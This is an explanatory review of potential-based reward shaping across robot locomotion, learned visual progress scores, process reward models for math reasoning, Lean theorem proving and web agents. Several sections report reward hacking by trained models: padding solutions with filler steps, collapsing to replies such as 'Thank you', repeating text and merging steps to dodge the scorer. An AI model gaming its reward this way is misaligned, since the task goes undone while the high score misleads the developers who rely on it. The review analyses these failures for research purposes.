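In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023) taught a simulated humanoid to run. The task reward depended mainly on how well the robot matched a commanded speed and turning rate, with penalties for jerky movement, high motor torque and failures such as tipping over. The researchers also wrote three scores: for keeping the body upright, for keeping it at a height of 0.60 m, and for holding the legs symmetrically without turning them inward or outward.

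They trained the robot ten times with the scores as level rewards, ten times with the scores as potentials, and ten times with the task reward alone. They compared the three groups by task reward only. All three performed similarly, though the runs with potentials reached a slightly higher task reward slightly sooner.

The variance between runs was also lower with potentials, at 0.946, compared with 1.905 for level rewards and 2.025 for the task reward alone. But with only ten runs, a twofold difference in variance could be due to chance.

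Robots trained on the task reward alone ran with their legs turned inward and often failed in fast turns. Adding the scores in either form corrected this gait. A potential can't change which gait is best, but it can help a learner avoid settling on a poor one.

When the height score was used as a level reward, the robot ran at an average height of 0.596 m, almost exactly the 0.60 m target, compared with 0.639 m when the score was used as a potential. The level reward made height part of the goal, because the robot received reward for every step near the target. The potential left the robot freer to run at a height that suited running.

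Jeon and colleagues also varied the weight of one score at a time, from a tenth of its tuned value to ten times that value. Performance changed far less with potentials than with level rewards. With heavily weighted level rewards, the robot did worse at the task in order to raise the score. This happened especially with the score for staying upright, because a running robot needs to lean into turns. The researchers recommend potentials mainly because they are easier to tune.

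The robot's shaping terms were only approximately potential-based. Jeon and colleagues set γ to 1 in these terms because including it made training unstable, but the learner still discounted rewards by 0.99. They acknowledge that this gives up policy invariance.

One likely reason is that shaping terms can penalize small improvements when potentials are positive. The robot acts 100 times a second, so a score that climbs steadily from 0.5 to 1 in one second rises by only 0.005 per step. With γ = 0.99, the shaping term is negative on every step.

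Without γ, the added reward is a raw difference reward, which equals the shaping term plus 1% of the level reward. Even at ten times the weight, this extra level reward is only a tenth of the original score per step, which may be why large weights did so little harm. If the learner's discount factor were 0.9, the extra level reward would be ten times as large.

The experiment therefore supports rewarding changes in a score instead of its level, but it doesn't test policy invariance. The raw difference reward also does little harm in a running task, because the leftover term encourages the robot to stay upright at a sensible height, which it should do anyway, and there is no final state for it to avoid.

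### Progress scores from camera images

A formula can score a robot's height, but it's much harder to write one for how well a robot has folded a shirt. Researchers have therefore trained models to estimate progress from images.

Tan and colleagues trained the Robo-Dopamine model on about 3,400 hours of video of robots and people, then adapted it to each new task with a single human demonstration. The model averages three estimates of progress. One adds up the changes since the start, another compares the current images with the starting state, and the third compares them with the goal.

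The robot receives a shaping term that uses this estimate as the potential. It also receives a task reward of 1 when the estimate reaches 0.95, so nobody has to watch and judge each attempt.

The researchers tested the method on ten simulated tasks and eight real ones, including inserting a part, completing a circuit and putting the cap on a pen. They compared it with imitation of 50 demonstrations and with reinforcement learning that used only a reward for success. The table also gives the number of attempts each method needed to reach 80% of its own final success rate:

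| Method | Simulated tasks: success | Attempts | Real tasks: success | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 31.5% | – | 9.8% | – |
| Success reward only | 79.9% | 560 | 68.0% | 183 |
| Robo-Dopamine | 81.0% | 395 | 95.2% | 150 |

The simulated results fit the theory well. Both reinforcement learning methods reached nearly the same success rate, but the one with reward shaping needed about 30% fewer attempts.

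On the real tasks, Robo-Dopamine's success rate was 27 percentage points higher. Faster learning can raise the final success rate when training time is short. The two systems also used different learning methods, so the reward may not explain the whole gap.

The researchers then removed parts of the system and tested it on three of the real tasks:

| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| Full system | 85.0% |
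| Only the estimate from accumulated changes | 70.0% |
| Only the comparison with the start | 65.7% |
| Only the comparison with the goal | 62.5% |
| No demonstration to adapt the model | 63.2% |
| No policy-invariant shaping | 41.3% |

Without the demonstration, the model sometimes rewarded poor actions and penalized good ones, and the success rate fell by 21.8 points even though the system still used the potential-based form. Using a single estimate of progress lowered the success rate by 15 to 22.5 points.

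Removing policy-invariant shaping had the largest effect and led to the stalling mentioned earlier. This seems to conflict with Jeon and colleagues' finding that giving up exact invariance made training more stable. Part of the explanation may be that a robot arm can stop just short of completing its task, while a running task has no end point.

The missing γ alone doesn't explain the stalling, as the discussion of Tan and colleagues' proof showed. Errors in the score or incomplete learning probably contributed.

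### Potentials from comparing images

A less demanding approach is to use an existing model that interprets images and text to pick which of two pictures is closer to the goal. Müller and Kudenko did this in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*. They trained a small network on these choices to score the preferred pictures higher, and used its output as a potential between 0 and 0.9.

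They tested the method on seven tasks for simulated robot arms, such as pressing a button, opening a door and turning on a stove burner. The task reward was 1 for every step with the object in its goal position. One baseline used only this reward. Another used a dense reward written by people with access to the exact positions of objects. A third, called RL-VLM-F, also learned a score from a model's comparisons of pictures, but added the score itself as a reward rather than the change in score.

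Müller and Kudenko report discounted returns from the task reward instead of success rates, because returns also reflect how quickly and reliably the robot reaches the goal. Over five runs per method, adding the potentials gave higher returns than the task reward alone in every task, though only slightly higher for opening a door and a drawer. On the button task, returns were also higher than with the reward written by people.

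The level reward gave similar improvements for opening a window and a microwave. But it interfered with learning on the button, burner and light-switch tasks, where mistaken comparisons created incentives that conflicted with the goal.

On sample images from the seven tasks, the models' preferences were correct between 48% and 75% of the time. Always choosing the first picture would have been correct 49.5% of the time. In four of the tasks, the model preferred the second picture in at least 80% of comparisons.

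To isolate the effect of such errors, Müller and Kudenko replaced the model with a program that gave the right answer except in a chosen share of cases, where it gave the opposite. They trained 20 agents at each accuracy level on the door task. Agents generally learned faster as accuracy increased, with clear gains from about 60%. Below 50%, they did worse early in training than agents without shaping, because the potential led them away from the door.

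Even when every comparison was wrong, the agents eventually learned the task and overtook the unshaped agents. The researchers suggest that the misleading potential may still have encouraged useful exploration. But agents could sometimes solve this task by chance. If success were much rarer, a reversed potential might keep the agent from ever finding the goal.

### Progress in text-based tasks

Zhao and colleagues used a similar progress score for language-model agents on tasks from ALFWorld, which simulates household chores, and ScienceWorld, which simulates simple science experiments. For each task, they created an ordered list of milestones from the task description and one successful attempt. They then used a separate model to estimate how far through the list the agent had progressed.

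The agent received the task reward plus the progress reward with mismatched discount factors described earlier. The comparison was GRPO, a training method that scores each attempt relative to others at the same task. Here it used only the final outcome. Average success rates over three runs were:

| Agent's model | ALFWorld: outcome only | With progress | ScienceWorld: outcome only | With progress |
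|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.9% | 60.5% | 51.6% | 55.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.7% | 72.1% | 66.4% | 74.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 48.4% | 53.6% | 43.0% | 46.1% |

Success rose by about 5 percentage points on average, even though the judging model placed agents on the correct milestone only 87% of the time in ALFWorld and 70% in ScienceWorld.

The experiment doesn't show whether the mismatch in discounting helped. The comparison method gave every action in an attempt the same credit, while the new method credited each step separately. The gains could be due to either the per-step credit or the progress score. Because of the mismatch, errors in the score can also change which policy is best.

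### How reliable are progress scores?

A reward can be useful without measuring progress accurately. In their survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that a robot's performance also depends on how it explores, its learning method and its surroundings. Better performance alone therefore doesn't prove that the reward tracks progress.

Many models learn to estimate progress from the order of frames in successful demonstrations, on the assumption that later frames are closer to completion. Real progress is less regular, because a robot may spend a long time aligning a part, complete a major step in a moment, or undo earlier work. A model trained only on smooth, successful demonstrations may learn to measure elapsed time instead of progress.

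Memory is another difficulty. If a robot has to put several identical objects in a box, picking up the second looks much like picking up the first. A model that considers only the current image can't tell how much work the robot has finished.

Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *RoboValue*, tested for these errors with 2,792 recordings of robots performing 35 two-armed tasks, some simulated and some real. In the basic test, they measured how well a model's scores followed the order of frames in a successful recording, with 1 for a perfect match. They then played recordings forwards and backwards to check whether the scores rose in forward play and fell in reverse. A model whose scores always rose with time would average 0 on this second test.

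Other recordings contained states that looked alike but came at different stages of the task. The researchers also included failed attempts to correct a mistake, where the score should fall once the failure becomes visible. The results for four of the models were:

| Model | Forward order | Forwards and backwards | Similar-looking states | Score fell after a failed correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
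| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 48% |
| TOPReward-32B | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.91 | 28% |
| Robo-Dopamine-8B | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.11 | 52% |
| Robo-Dopamine 2.0-8B | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.19 | 49% |

GPT-6.1 Sol is a general-purpose model from OpenAI, and TOPReward uses the probability that a model would output that the task is complete. Neither received a demonstration of the task, but both versions of Robo-Dopamine did.

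TOPReward's scores followed successful recordings closely, but they often kept rising when the recordings ran backwards. Its high result for similar-looking states may have the same cause, because those recordings also moved steadily towards success. A score that rises regardless of progress would encourage a robot to prolong the episode if it were used as a level reward. It would give little guidance as a potential, because it would rise by the same amount whatever the robot did.

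All four models had trouble with failed corrections. Even GPT-6.1 Sol, which did well on the other three tests, lowered its score in only about half of these cases. Robo-Dopamine 2.0 raised its score during 76% of the attempted corrections, which is reasonable while the robot is making progress towards fixing the mistake. But in about half of the failures, its score didn't fall afterwards.

In 61% of recordings where a robot carried on without correcting a mistake, Robo-Dopamine 2.0's score rose overall. Liu and colleagues count any such rise as an error. This may be too strict for tasks with independent parts, since a robot that fails to place one cup can still make progress by placing another.

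*Robo-Dopamine 2.0* (2026) was designed to address several of these weaknesses by giving the model images from earlier in the task and training it on failures, recoveries and unfamiliar states. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the new model's scores followed the order of frames better than the original's, especially in new surroundings. But it improved only slightly on similar-looking states, so access to earlier images doesn't guarantee that a model will keep track of completed work.

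Both versions were also largely insensitive to changes in the written instructions. The researchers showed each model a successful recording with the correct instruction and with four altered ones that changed details such as the object or where to put it. The 8B versions gave the correct instruction the highest score in only about 1% of cases. They seem to measure progress against the goal in the demonstration, which is less of a problem when the demonstration matches the task.

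*Position* (2026), a paper calling for more data on bad robot behavior, reports a related bias in three leading models, which gave more reward than human evaluators did to clumsy work, unsafe contact and shortcuts that only looked like success. The paper attributes this bias to training data that contains mostly successes, because failures take up time and can damage equipment.

### What a potential protects against

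Suppose a robot has jammed a plug against the edge of a socket, and a progress model wrongly scores this state at 0.9. To succeed, the robot must pull the plug back, which takes one step and lowers the score to 0.5. It then needs ten more steps to insert the plug correctly and earn a task reward of 1. With γ = 0.99, the returns are:

| Reward | Stay jammed | Pull back and insert |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward alone | 0 | 0.90 |
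| Task reward and shaping term | −0.90 | 0.00 |
| Task reward and level reward | 90 | less than 11 |

With the level reward, the false score makes staying jammed the best policy. The shaping term lowers both returns by 0.9, so pulling back remains better by the same margin as before, no matter how wrong the score is.

But the robot still has to discover that pulling back is better. Its first step away from the socket has a reward of 0.99 × 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.405, while staying has a reward of −0.009. Early in training, the robot may therefore learn to stay, and a short training run could end before it learns to pull back. Müller and Kudenko's agents faced the same problem when most of the comparisons were wrong.

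Random errors can also slow learning. Suppose a task takes 200 steps, so progress rises by an average of 0.005 per step, and each estimate is equally likely to be 0.1 too high or too low. On half of the steps, the errors in consecutive estimates differ by 0.2, which is 40 times the real progress. These errors cancel over the whole episode, provided the program subtracts the same estimates it added, but the robot can learn almost nothing from a single reward about whether its last action helped.

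Tan and colleagues offer a partial remedy for errors in unfamiliar situations. Their model makes one estimate by comparison with the start and another by comparison with the goal. The two tend to differ in unfamiliar situations, so an optional version of the system changes the score less when they do. This doesn't correct for errors that both estimates share.

The guarantee also requires a task reward that doesn't depend on the faulty score. In Robo-Dopamine, an estimate of 0.95 or higher counts as success. If the model scored the jammed plug at 0.97, the robot would receive the full task reward for jamming it. The shaping term would then preserve the wrong goal, because the task reward itself would be wrong.

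Such mistakes are a realistic concern. Tan and colleagues tested their model on 180 recordings of successes, partial successes and failures, and it classified 92.8% correctly and 13 incorrectly. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the original 8B model gave a successful attempt a higher final score than an unsuccessful one in 80% of pairs, and version 2.0 did so in 86%.

A robot that trains against such a judge may exploit the judge's errors more often than these rates suggest, because the reward for each false success encourages the robot to repeat it. Müller and Kudenko avoided this risk because their simulator reported whether the object had reached its goal. For a real robot, a separate sensor or a person could make that check.

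## Experiments with language models

A language model that writes out the solution to a math problem has the same difficulty as a robot with a sparse reward. A program can check the final answer, but the result doesn't show which of the earlier lines helped. Researchers have therefore trained other models to score the lines and tried several ways of turning the scores into rewards.

The state is the problem together with everything written so far, and each action adds a step. The text only grows, so the model never returns to an earlier state. But it can still prolong its answer with steps that score well but don't help solve the problem.

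### Process reward models

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, while an outcome reward model scores the solution as a whole. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), separates two meanings a step's score can have. It can estimate the chance that a solution continuing from that step will reach the right answer, or indicate whether the step itself is correct. The first is a natural potential, while the second is a weaker measure of progress, since a line such as "x = x" is correct but useless.

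Process reward models are good at choosing between finished solutions. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) used one to pick the best of 1,024 solutions to each problem in MATH, a set of competition problems. The chosen solutions were right 62.6% of the time, compared with 57.4% for the most common answer and 42.4% for a single attempt.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the advantage of process reward models in training is unclear, and that rewarding only the outcome can work better.

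The obvious way to train with step scores is to add them up, which gives a level reward at each step. If every step scores 0.9, a five-step solution gets 4.5 and a ten-step solution gets 9, even if the last five steps only restate the first five. Better scoring wouldn't solve this, because a restatement of a correct step is also correct but doesn't change the chance of a right answer.

### Needless steps, Clip and Delta

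In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) showed the sum's effect in practice. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. To label steps for the process reward model, they had a larger model try eight times to finish the solution from each step, and they counted the step as correct if any attempt reached the right answer. Under this rule, a harmless filler step that follows good work should also get a good label.

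The trained model learned to write many short steps that did nothing to solve the problem, and eventually steps of a single word or an emoji. In one example, the first five steps scored between 0.93 and 0.98, for a total of 4.78. Later steps such as "Step ready" and "Step nothing" scored 0.12 and 0.13. The whole response had a return of about 146. A correct answer received a reward of 5, so 39 filler steps at 0.13 each would add up to more than the reward for solving the problem.

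They proposed two repairs. Clip subtracts a threshold η from each score and removes anything above zero:

min(score − η, 0).

Good steps then earn nothing and poor ones are penalized, so adding unnecessary steps can't raise the total. This is similar to the fix for loitering that subtracts the highest score from every state, and it has the same drawback of favoring short solutions, because each further step risks another penalty.

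Delta uses differences. For a solution with K steps, where rₖ is the score of step k, the reward for step k is

- rₖ − rₖ₊₁ if k is less than K − 1,
- rₖ if k = K − 1,
- 0 for the last step, which the reward for a correct answer already covers.

Each step's reward is its own score minus the next step's score, the reverse of the subtraction in the shaping term. With scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.7, the rewards are 0.3, −0.2, 0.8 and 0, because the third step keeps its full score and the last step gets zero. The rewards add up to 0.9, the score of the first step, and would do so however many steps came later.

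Later steps' scores still affect learning, even though they cancel out of the total, because the learner credits each step only with the rewards from that step onwards. This method assumes that an action can't affect earlier rewards. Delta breaks this assumption, because it subtracts the score of step k from the reward for step k − 1. In the example, the rewards from step 2 onwards add up to −0.2 + 0.8 = 0.6, which is the score of step 2. Gao and colleagues prove that, in general, every step except the last gets credit for its own score plus the reward for a correct answer.

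Delta therefore still credits each step with its own score, but not with the scores of later steps. It is as if the learner used γ = 0 for the step scores and γ = 1 for the answer. If the score were a true potential and there were no discounting, the shaping rewards from step k onwards would add up to −rₖ₋₁ whatever the model wrote next. Under Delta, by contrast, a step that scores 0.4 higher than another gets 0.4 more credit. With a reward of 5 for a correct answer, this extra credit can make up for a chance of success that is 8 percentage points lower.

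A small incentive to keep writing also remains. The last step gets no score, so if the chance of a right answer stays the same, adding a step that scores 0.5 gets more credit at any point than finishing. Applying Clip before Delta removes this incentive, because a clipped score is never above zero.

On the MATH test problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter model got these results:

| Training reward | Accuracy, most likely answer | Accuracy, random sampling |
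|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.9% | 16.8% |
| Correct answer only | 30.6% | 27.1% |
| Plus summed step scores | 11.2% | 14.7% |
| Plus Clip | 30.3% | 28.4% |
| Plus Delta | 30.7% | 28.0% |
| Plus Clip, then Delta | 31.4% | 28.2% |

The row for summed scores is from the first of five passes through the training data, because accuracy fell further after that.

Delta clearly prevents the collapse, but it is hardly better than ignoring the step scores. In the first column, it beats the reward for correct answers alone by 0.1 percentage points, or five of the 5,000 test problems. Across all six models that Gao and colleagues trained, Clip and Delta together raised accuracy by an average of about 0.4 points for the most likely answer and 1.2 points under random sampling.

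They also examined two simpler remedies, dividing the total by the number of steps and subtracting a fixed penalty for each step. When solutions were padded by hand, both remedies could still result in a higher score for the padded version. For example, repeating a sentence that scores above average raises the average.

### The lowest score instead of the sum

When people use step scores to choose between finished solutions, they often judge a solution by its worst step, since one mistake can spoil a proof. Cheng and colleagues brought this rule into training. If w is the step with the lowest score, the credit for step t is

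- min(rₜ, …, rₙ) if t is at or before w,
- 0 if t comes after w.

For scores of 0.9, −0.5 and 0.3, the credits are −0.5, −0.5 and 0. The first step gets −0.5 because it led to the second, and the third gets 0 because it comes after the lowest score. In practice, the researchers approximate the minimum by multiplying each score by a weight that is much larger for low scores. The rest of the training program stays the same. The shaping theorem's guarantee doesn't apply to this method because the minimum isn't a difference between scores.

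One of the paper's examples shows why using the minimum score helps. A response began with three steps of planning, which scored well, followed by six steps of calculation that contained mistakes. Summing the scores made the planning more likely and the faulty calculation less likely. A model trained this way learns to explain how it would solve a problem and then stop. Using the minimum instead of the sum made every step less likely, especially the first mistake.

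With the sum, training collapsed after 25 updates. After 80, the average score on five math benchmarks was around 30%, lower than before training. With the minimum, the same scorer produced useful rewards. The averages on the five benchmarks were:

| Model | Before training | Correct answer only | Minimum only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
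| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

Training for the last column used correct answers for only a tenth of the 8,000 problems. Training with step scores also needed about 30% as many updates as training on correct answers to reach a given accuracy on one benchmark.

The 53.3% average overstates how well the combined method works. Most of its 5-point lead over rewarding correct answers alone comes from AMC23, a benchmark with 40 problems, where the combined method solved nine more. The other four benchmarks together account for half a point. The reported scores also come from the best version saved during each run, so they don't reflect anything that went wrong later.

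In every run that relied on step scores alone, the model eventually learned to give almost no answer, writing only "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The process reward model gave these outputs high scores because it reads from left to right and could not take into account that no solution would follow. In the run described in most detail, this began after 270 updates.

Taking the minimum makes this failure more attractive because it favors short responses. Adding a step can never raise the minimum, but it can lower it. Suppose each step of an honest solution has a 5% chance of getting a low score. A ten-step solution then contains a low score about 40% of the time, compared with 5% for a one-line reply. Summing positive scores instead favors long responses.

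A related failure came from how the researchers calculated each response's baseline, the average they subtract before updating the model. One version penalized responses with more steps. The scorer used blank lines to separate steps, so the model stopped leaving blank lines and wrote its whole solution as one step.

Checking a few real answers prevented the empty replies. But when the researchers doubled the weight on step scores, a run with answer checking also collapsed. Some very long, repetitive responses happened to end in the right answer and earned the full reward. Within five updates, the model had learned to repeat itself until it ran out of space.

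The rules are easier to compare on invented scores. Suppose a three-step solution scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9. A padded version adds ten filler steps that score 0.5 each, and a one-line reply of "Thank you" scores 0.9. Leaving out the reward for a correct answer, the totals are:

| Rule | Three steps | Padded | "Thank you" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.6 | 7.6 | 0.9 |
| Clip, with η = 0.8 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
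| Delta | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Minimum | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Shaping term, with γ = 1 and a potential of 0 at the start | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the shaping term gives all three the same total and leaves the decision entirely to the reward for a correct answer.

### Progress under another policy

In *Rewarding Progress* (2024), Setlur and colleagues proposed rewarding a step for how much it changes the chance of success under a "prover", a policy other than the one being trained. If the prover would solve a problem 20% of the time from the beginning and 60% of the time when given the first step, that step earns 0.4. Restating the step earns nothing, because the prover's chance of success stays at 60%.

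The progress reward is potential-based shaping with the prover's state values as the potential and γ = 1, except that it keeps the final value instead of resetting it to zero. The final value is the prover's chance of success once the solution is finished, which is 1 if the solution is correct and 0 if it is wrong. With a starting value of 0.2, the progress rewards add up to 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 for a correct solution and −0.2 for a wrong one.

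Keeping a final score usually changes the goal, but here the final score is a second copy of the task reward, so it favors the same solutions. If the learner adds up progress over the rest of the solution, the best policies stay the same for any positive weight on progress.

They can change if the learner credits each step only with its own progress. Suppose the prover's current chance is 40%, and the model can choose between two steps:

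| | Step A | Step B |
|---|---|---|
| Model's chance of success afterwards | 90% | 80% |
| Prover's chance of success afterwards | 10% | 60% |
| Success plus this step's progress | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0 |
| Success plus all later progress as well | 1.4 | 1.2 |

Step A is better for the model, perhaps because it starts a method that the prover can't carry through. Credit for immediate progress alone favors B. When the learner also counts later progress, A recovers the credit it lost, because the rest of its solution raises the prover's chance of success from 10% to 90% on average.

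Like any reference policy, the prover can be too weak to help, but it can also be too strong. A prover that recovers from any mistake has nearly the same chance of success after every step, so measured progress barely differs between good and bad steps. If the prover is the model itself, average progress is the model's own advantage, which many training algorithms already estimate.

### Proofs in Lean

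Lean is a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. A proof is largely a series of commands called tactics, and when a proof fails, Lean reports where the errors are. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) used these reports to score each tactic, which avoids the mistakes of a learned scorer. Every tactic in a successful proof scores 1. In a failed proof, tactics before the first error score −0.05, and the rest score −0.1.

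They trained two 7-billion-parameter models and compared the results with training that rewarded only successful whole proofs. On two benchmarks, with 32 or 64 attempts per theorem, adding tactic scores raised the share of theorems proved by 0 to 1.4 percentage points. The best result on MiniF2F, a set of mostly competition-level problems, was 59.2%, compared with 57.9% for whole-proof rewards and 56.7% before training.

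Kim and Yun credit each tactic with only its own score, without adding the scores of later tactics. When they tried adding them, the 59.2% fell to 57.5%, which they attribute to unstable training. Adding the scores also gives a successful proof with ten tactics twice as much reward as one with five, which is the same incentive that produced needless steps in math solutions.

The researchers relate their scores to potential-based shaping. Ideally, the potential would be the chance of completing a valid proof from the current point, which rises as the proof proceeds and drops to zero at the first error. They don't estimate this chance, but show instead that for any single proof, working backwards from the end gives potentials whose differences equal the scores.

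Any list of numbers can be written as changes in a potential, so doing this with the scores from one proof attempt proves little. Take two attempts at the same theorem, each with three tactics. If the first succeeds, its scores are 1, 1 and 1, and working backwards gives the starting state a potential of −3. If the second fails at its second tactic, its scores are −0.05, −0.1 and −0.1, and the same starting state gets a potential of 0.25. These values can't both come from a real potential, which has one value per state. Kim and Yun say they use shaping only to explain their design and claim no guarantee about the best policy.

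Lean's reports also don't measure progress. In one failed proof about an unknown function, the trained model applied the given equation to nine pairs of numbers and then called a tactic that can't reason about unknown functions. Lean accepted the nine applications, so they got only the mild penalty, even though they didn't advance the proof.

### Agents that use websites

Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026), in *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, trained an agent to carry out tasks on websites, such as finding the address of a code repository. A stronger model splits each task into subgoals. A second network, the potential critic, learns to estimate progress on a scale from 0 to 1. If an agent reaches the first of three subgoals after two steps, reaches the second after four, and finishes after nine, the training labels rise from 0 to 0.33, 0.67 and 1 at those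 points. Between subgoals, the labels rise by an equal amount at every step, so the estimate partly measures elapsed time.

Completing the subgoals is an imperfect indicator of success. In a test on recorded attempts, about 21% of those that completed every subgoal failed the task, and about 40% of the successful attempts skipped at least one subgoal.

The agent earns the task reward plus α[P(s') − P(s)], where P is the estimated progress and α is a weight. It completed 43.0% of the tasks in WebArena-Lite, a benchmark of 165 tasks on five websites. In a comparison averaged over three runs, the versions with and without the potential critic both started at a success rate of about 31%, and the version without it leveled off at about 35%.

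Wang and colleagues say that their method follows a looser, practical form of shaping. It departs from the theorem in several ways:

- **Discount.** The difference leaves out γ, although the agent's returns include it. If γ is below 1, some reward for time in high-progress states remains.
- **Final score.** The formula doesn't reset P to zero at the end, so an agent that stops on a page that looks 90% finished keeps most of the reward for getting there.
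- **Changing scorer.** The potential critic continues to learn while the agent trains. This does less harm than it might, because the program recalculates both terms of the difference with the current version for each batch of experience.

Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers say that the added reward doesn't bias the best policy away from the task. Part of their reason is that V, the network that estimates the agent's chance of success, learns only from final outcomes. But training V this way introduces a bias. With exact shaping, the correct estimate would be V − Φ, where Φ is the potential. An agent that uses V alone treats each gain in potential as permanent.

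Suppose one link raises estimated progress by 0.3 and leads to a 50% chance of success, while another doesn't change progress and leads to a 60% chance. With α = 1, a one-step estimate gives 0.8 for the first link and 0.6 for the second, so the agent prefers the worse link. Wang and colleagues reduce this bias, but don't remove it, by averaging the one-step estimate with one that covers the whole remaining episode and so counts later losses.

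The change in failures fits the incentives. Getting stuck partway fell from about 33% after imitation training to about 21%, while stopping at the wrong point rose to about 31%. The researchers point out that all their trained agents tend to stop too readily, because they are rewarded for ending successfully. The leftover progress score may add to this tendency, but the researchers didn't test this.

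The training also penalizes the agent for moving away from a reference model, as the math and Lean experiments do. The best policy under this penalty can differ from the best policy for the task, with or without shaping. For the web agent, the best policy under the penalty multiplies the reference model's probability for each action by exp(A/β), where A is the advantage and β sets the strength of the penalty. Exact shaping doesn't change advantages, so it wouldn't affect this policy. At β = 0.1, a bonus that doesn't cancel and adds 0.3 to an action's advantage multiplies the odds of that action by about 20.

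### Separating the scorer from the rule

Gao et al. and Cheng et al. each kept the scorer the same and changed only how they used its scores, so their results are good evidence that summing the scores causes harm that other rules avoid. The results are weaker evidence for using differences in particular, because the minimum, which isn't a difference, also prevented the early collapse. Under both delta and the minimum, a long response can't collect an unlimited total.

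None of the training runs used exact shaping, with the discount matched and the potential set to zero at the end. They also don't show how much the scorer contributed to the remaining problems. The empty replies depended on the scorer rating "Thank you" highly. Needless steps would have raised the reward even if the scorer had judged correctness perfectly, but the low-scoring filler in the 2024 example would not have done so if the scorer had given nonsense zero.

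An experiment with a nearly ideal scorer suggests that accuracy can matter a great deal. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a single competition problem. They knew the solution and gave partial credit for reaching any of five intermediate results, with another model as judge. Success rose from 3.9% to 92.2%, compared with 10.2% when they rewarded only the right answer. Because they trained and tested on the same problem, the result shows that accurate step rewards can lead a model to a solution it rarely finds, but not that the model became better at mathematics. The model could also gain little from padding with only five results to reward, so this experiment, too, doesn't separate the effect of the scorer from that of the reward rule.

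A model can learn to pursue partial credit instead of the correct answer, even when the partial credit is accurate. Clay and colleagues repeated the experiment with a version of the model they had first trained to avoid the correct answer. It never solved the problem, but its average reward rose to about 0.6 as it learned to reach intermediate results. If the partial credit had been used only as a potential, with the final potential set to zero, those unfinished solutions would have earned no more total reward than a blank answer.
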